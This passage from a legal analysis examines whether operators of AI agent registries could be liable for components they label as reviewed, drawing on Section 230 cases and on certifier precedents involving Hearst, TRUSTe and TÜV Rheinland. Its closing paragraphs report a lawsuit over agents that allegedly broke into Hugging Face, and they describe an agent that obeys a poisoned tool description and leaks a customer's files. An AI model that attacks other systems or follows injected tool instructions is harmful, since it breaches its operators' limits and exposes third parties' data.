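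*Diep* makes the operator's exact words important in the retailer's case. A company that connected a Verified connector in June 2026 could quote Anthropic's statement that it had reviewed such connectors "for quality and security", but one that did so in November would have to explain why it relied on the label despite the warning beside it. Either company would need to show that the person who approved the connector had read the statement, most obviously with a dated approval file. The retailer's customers probably never saw the label, so they would struggle to show that they relied on it.

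A company also has fewer legal routes than Diep and Nagao did. One of the three laws protects only people who buy for personal or household use. Another, the Unfair Competition Law, lets plaintiffs recover what they paid but not wider damages, and California courts have refused to let large companies use it in disputes over their own contracts. The retailer would more likely sue for fraud or negligent misrepresentation.

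Section 230 also has limits that don't depend on advertising. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue over a Yahoo employee's broken promise to remove fake profiles of her. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), it allowed a claim that a website operator knew rapists were using the site to find victims and failed to warn users. A registry operator could face similar claims if it promises a company it will remove a component and then doesn't, or if it knows which accounts have installed malware and doesn't warn them. Failure to warn would be the better argument if the operator learned of the danger from an outside report, since warning users doesn't require it to monitor or remove anything.

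A marketplace may also lose Section 230 protection when it processes payments or recommends components. In litigation over casino-style games in the App Store, Judge Edward Davila ruled in 2025 that Section 230 did not protect Apple when it processed players' payments, and Apple (2026) has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Registries that list components for free are less exposed to that argument. A recommendation written by an agent may be a bigger risk, because the vendor's own model produces the text. Federal appeals courts disagree about automated recommendations generally. The Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that they were the platform's own speech, while the Ninth Circuit has treated them as publishing.

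### When certifiers answered for their seals

Before Section 230 existed, courts had already considered whether a company that vouches for someone else's product can be liable for it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, then slipped on a vinyl floor while wearing them and was injured. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had neither made nor sold the shoes, but it had told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good.

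In Hanberry v. Hearst Corp. (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who slipped in shoes bearing Good Housekeeping's seal to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst had presented itself as an independent examiner with special knowledge, profited from the seal, and intended buyers to rely on it. The court rejected her warranty and strict liability claims. It also held that Hearst could be liable only for flaws in the general design, since nobody would expect the magazine to have examined each pair. By the same reasoning, a registry's label would cover the version it examined but not a later release.

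In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), a case about a company's auditors, California's Supreme Court later limited negligent misrepresentation claims to people the auditor had intended to influence. A registry's label is meant to influence those who install components, so the retailer would qualify, but its customers probably wouldn't.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, doesn't have to show that any particular person relied on a seal. In 2014 it brought a case against TRUSTe, the privacy certifier whose customers Edelman had found less trustworthy than other sites. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked certified companies every year, but the FTC alleged that it skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its procedures. The case was about TRUSTe's false statement, so it didn't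 depend on whether any certified website had harmed anyone. A registry operator that advertised daily rescans and didn't run them could face the same charge.

In Europe, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland faced claims from people who may never have heard of it. It had approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone and could not have sold them in the EU without that approval. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a certifier in this role had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that an implant might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law. The claims took years and produced conflicting judgments, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

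| Certifier | Why reliance on the seal counted | What triggered liability |
|---|---|---|
| Hearst | The buyer saw the seal, and Hearst claimed to have examined the product | An allegedly careless examination |
| TRUSTe | The public could reasonably believe its description of the process | Skipped annual checks |
| TÜV Rheinland | The law required certification in order to protect patients | Failure to respond properly to warning signs |

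Agent registries are most exposed to claims like those against Hearst and TRUSTe, because those claims depend on what the certifier said about its own work. A registry operator that says only that it scanned a component, and did scan it, has made no false statement. The TÜV Rheinland litigation is a weaker comparison because no law requires a registry to approve a component before a publisher can distribute it.

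### Claims so far

No lawsuit over an agent registry's review seems to have been reported, and no regulator appears to have announced an enforcement action against a registry. People may still have suffered losses. Victims may not know which component caused a leak, and some disputes may have gone to private arbitration.

The closest pending case against a platform operator involves Salesforce, which moved for dismissal in May, according to the Northern District of California's *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* (2026). Rothauser's *Salesforce Must Face Claims Over Customer Data Breach* (2026) reports that a judge largely denied the motion. The plaintiffs are customers and employees of Allianz, Farmers and TransUnion who blame security weaknesses in the platform, so the case is not about a reviewed add-on. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data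 Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) describes a ruling that let parents and students from Los Angeles schools pursue negligence and consumer protection claims against Snowflake, a data storage company, even though its customer was the school district. An agent vendor therefore can't assume that only its direct customers will sue it.

In September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the conduct of the agents themselves, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and wants the court to prevent further attacks, while OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

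If a court accepted that argument, lawyers would try to extend it to an agent that obeys a poisoned tool description and leaks a customer's files. That would be difficult, because OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whereas the retailer runs its own agent under a contract that makes the retailer responsible for what the agent does. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.
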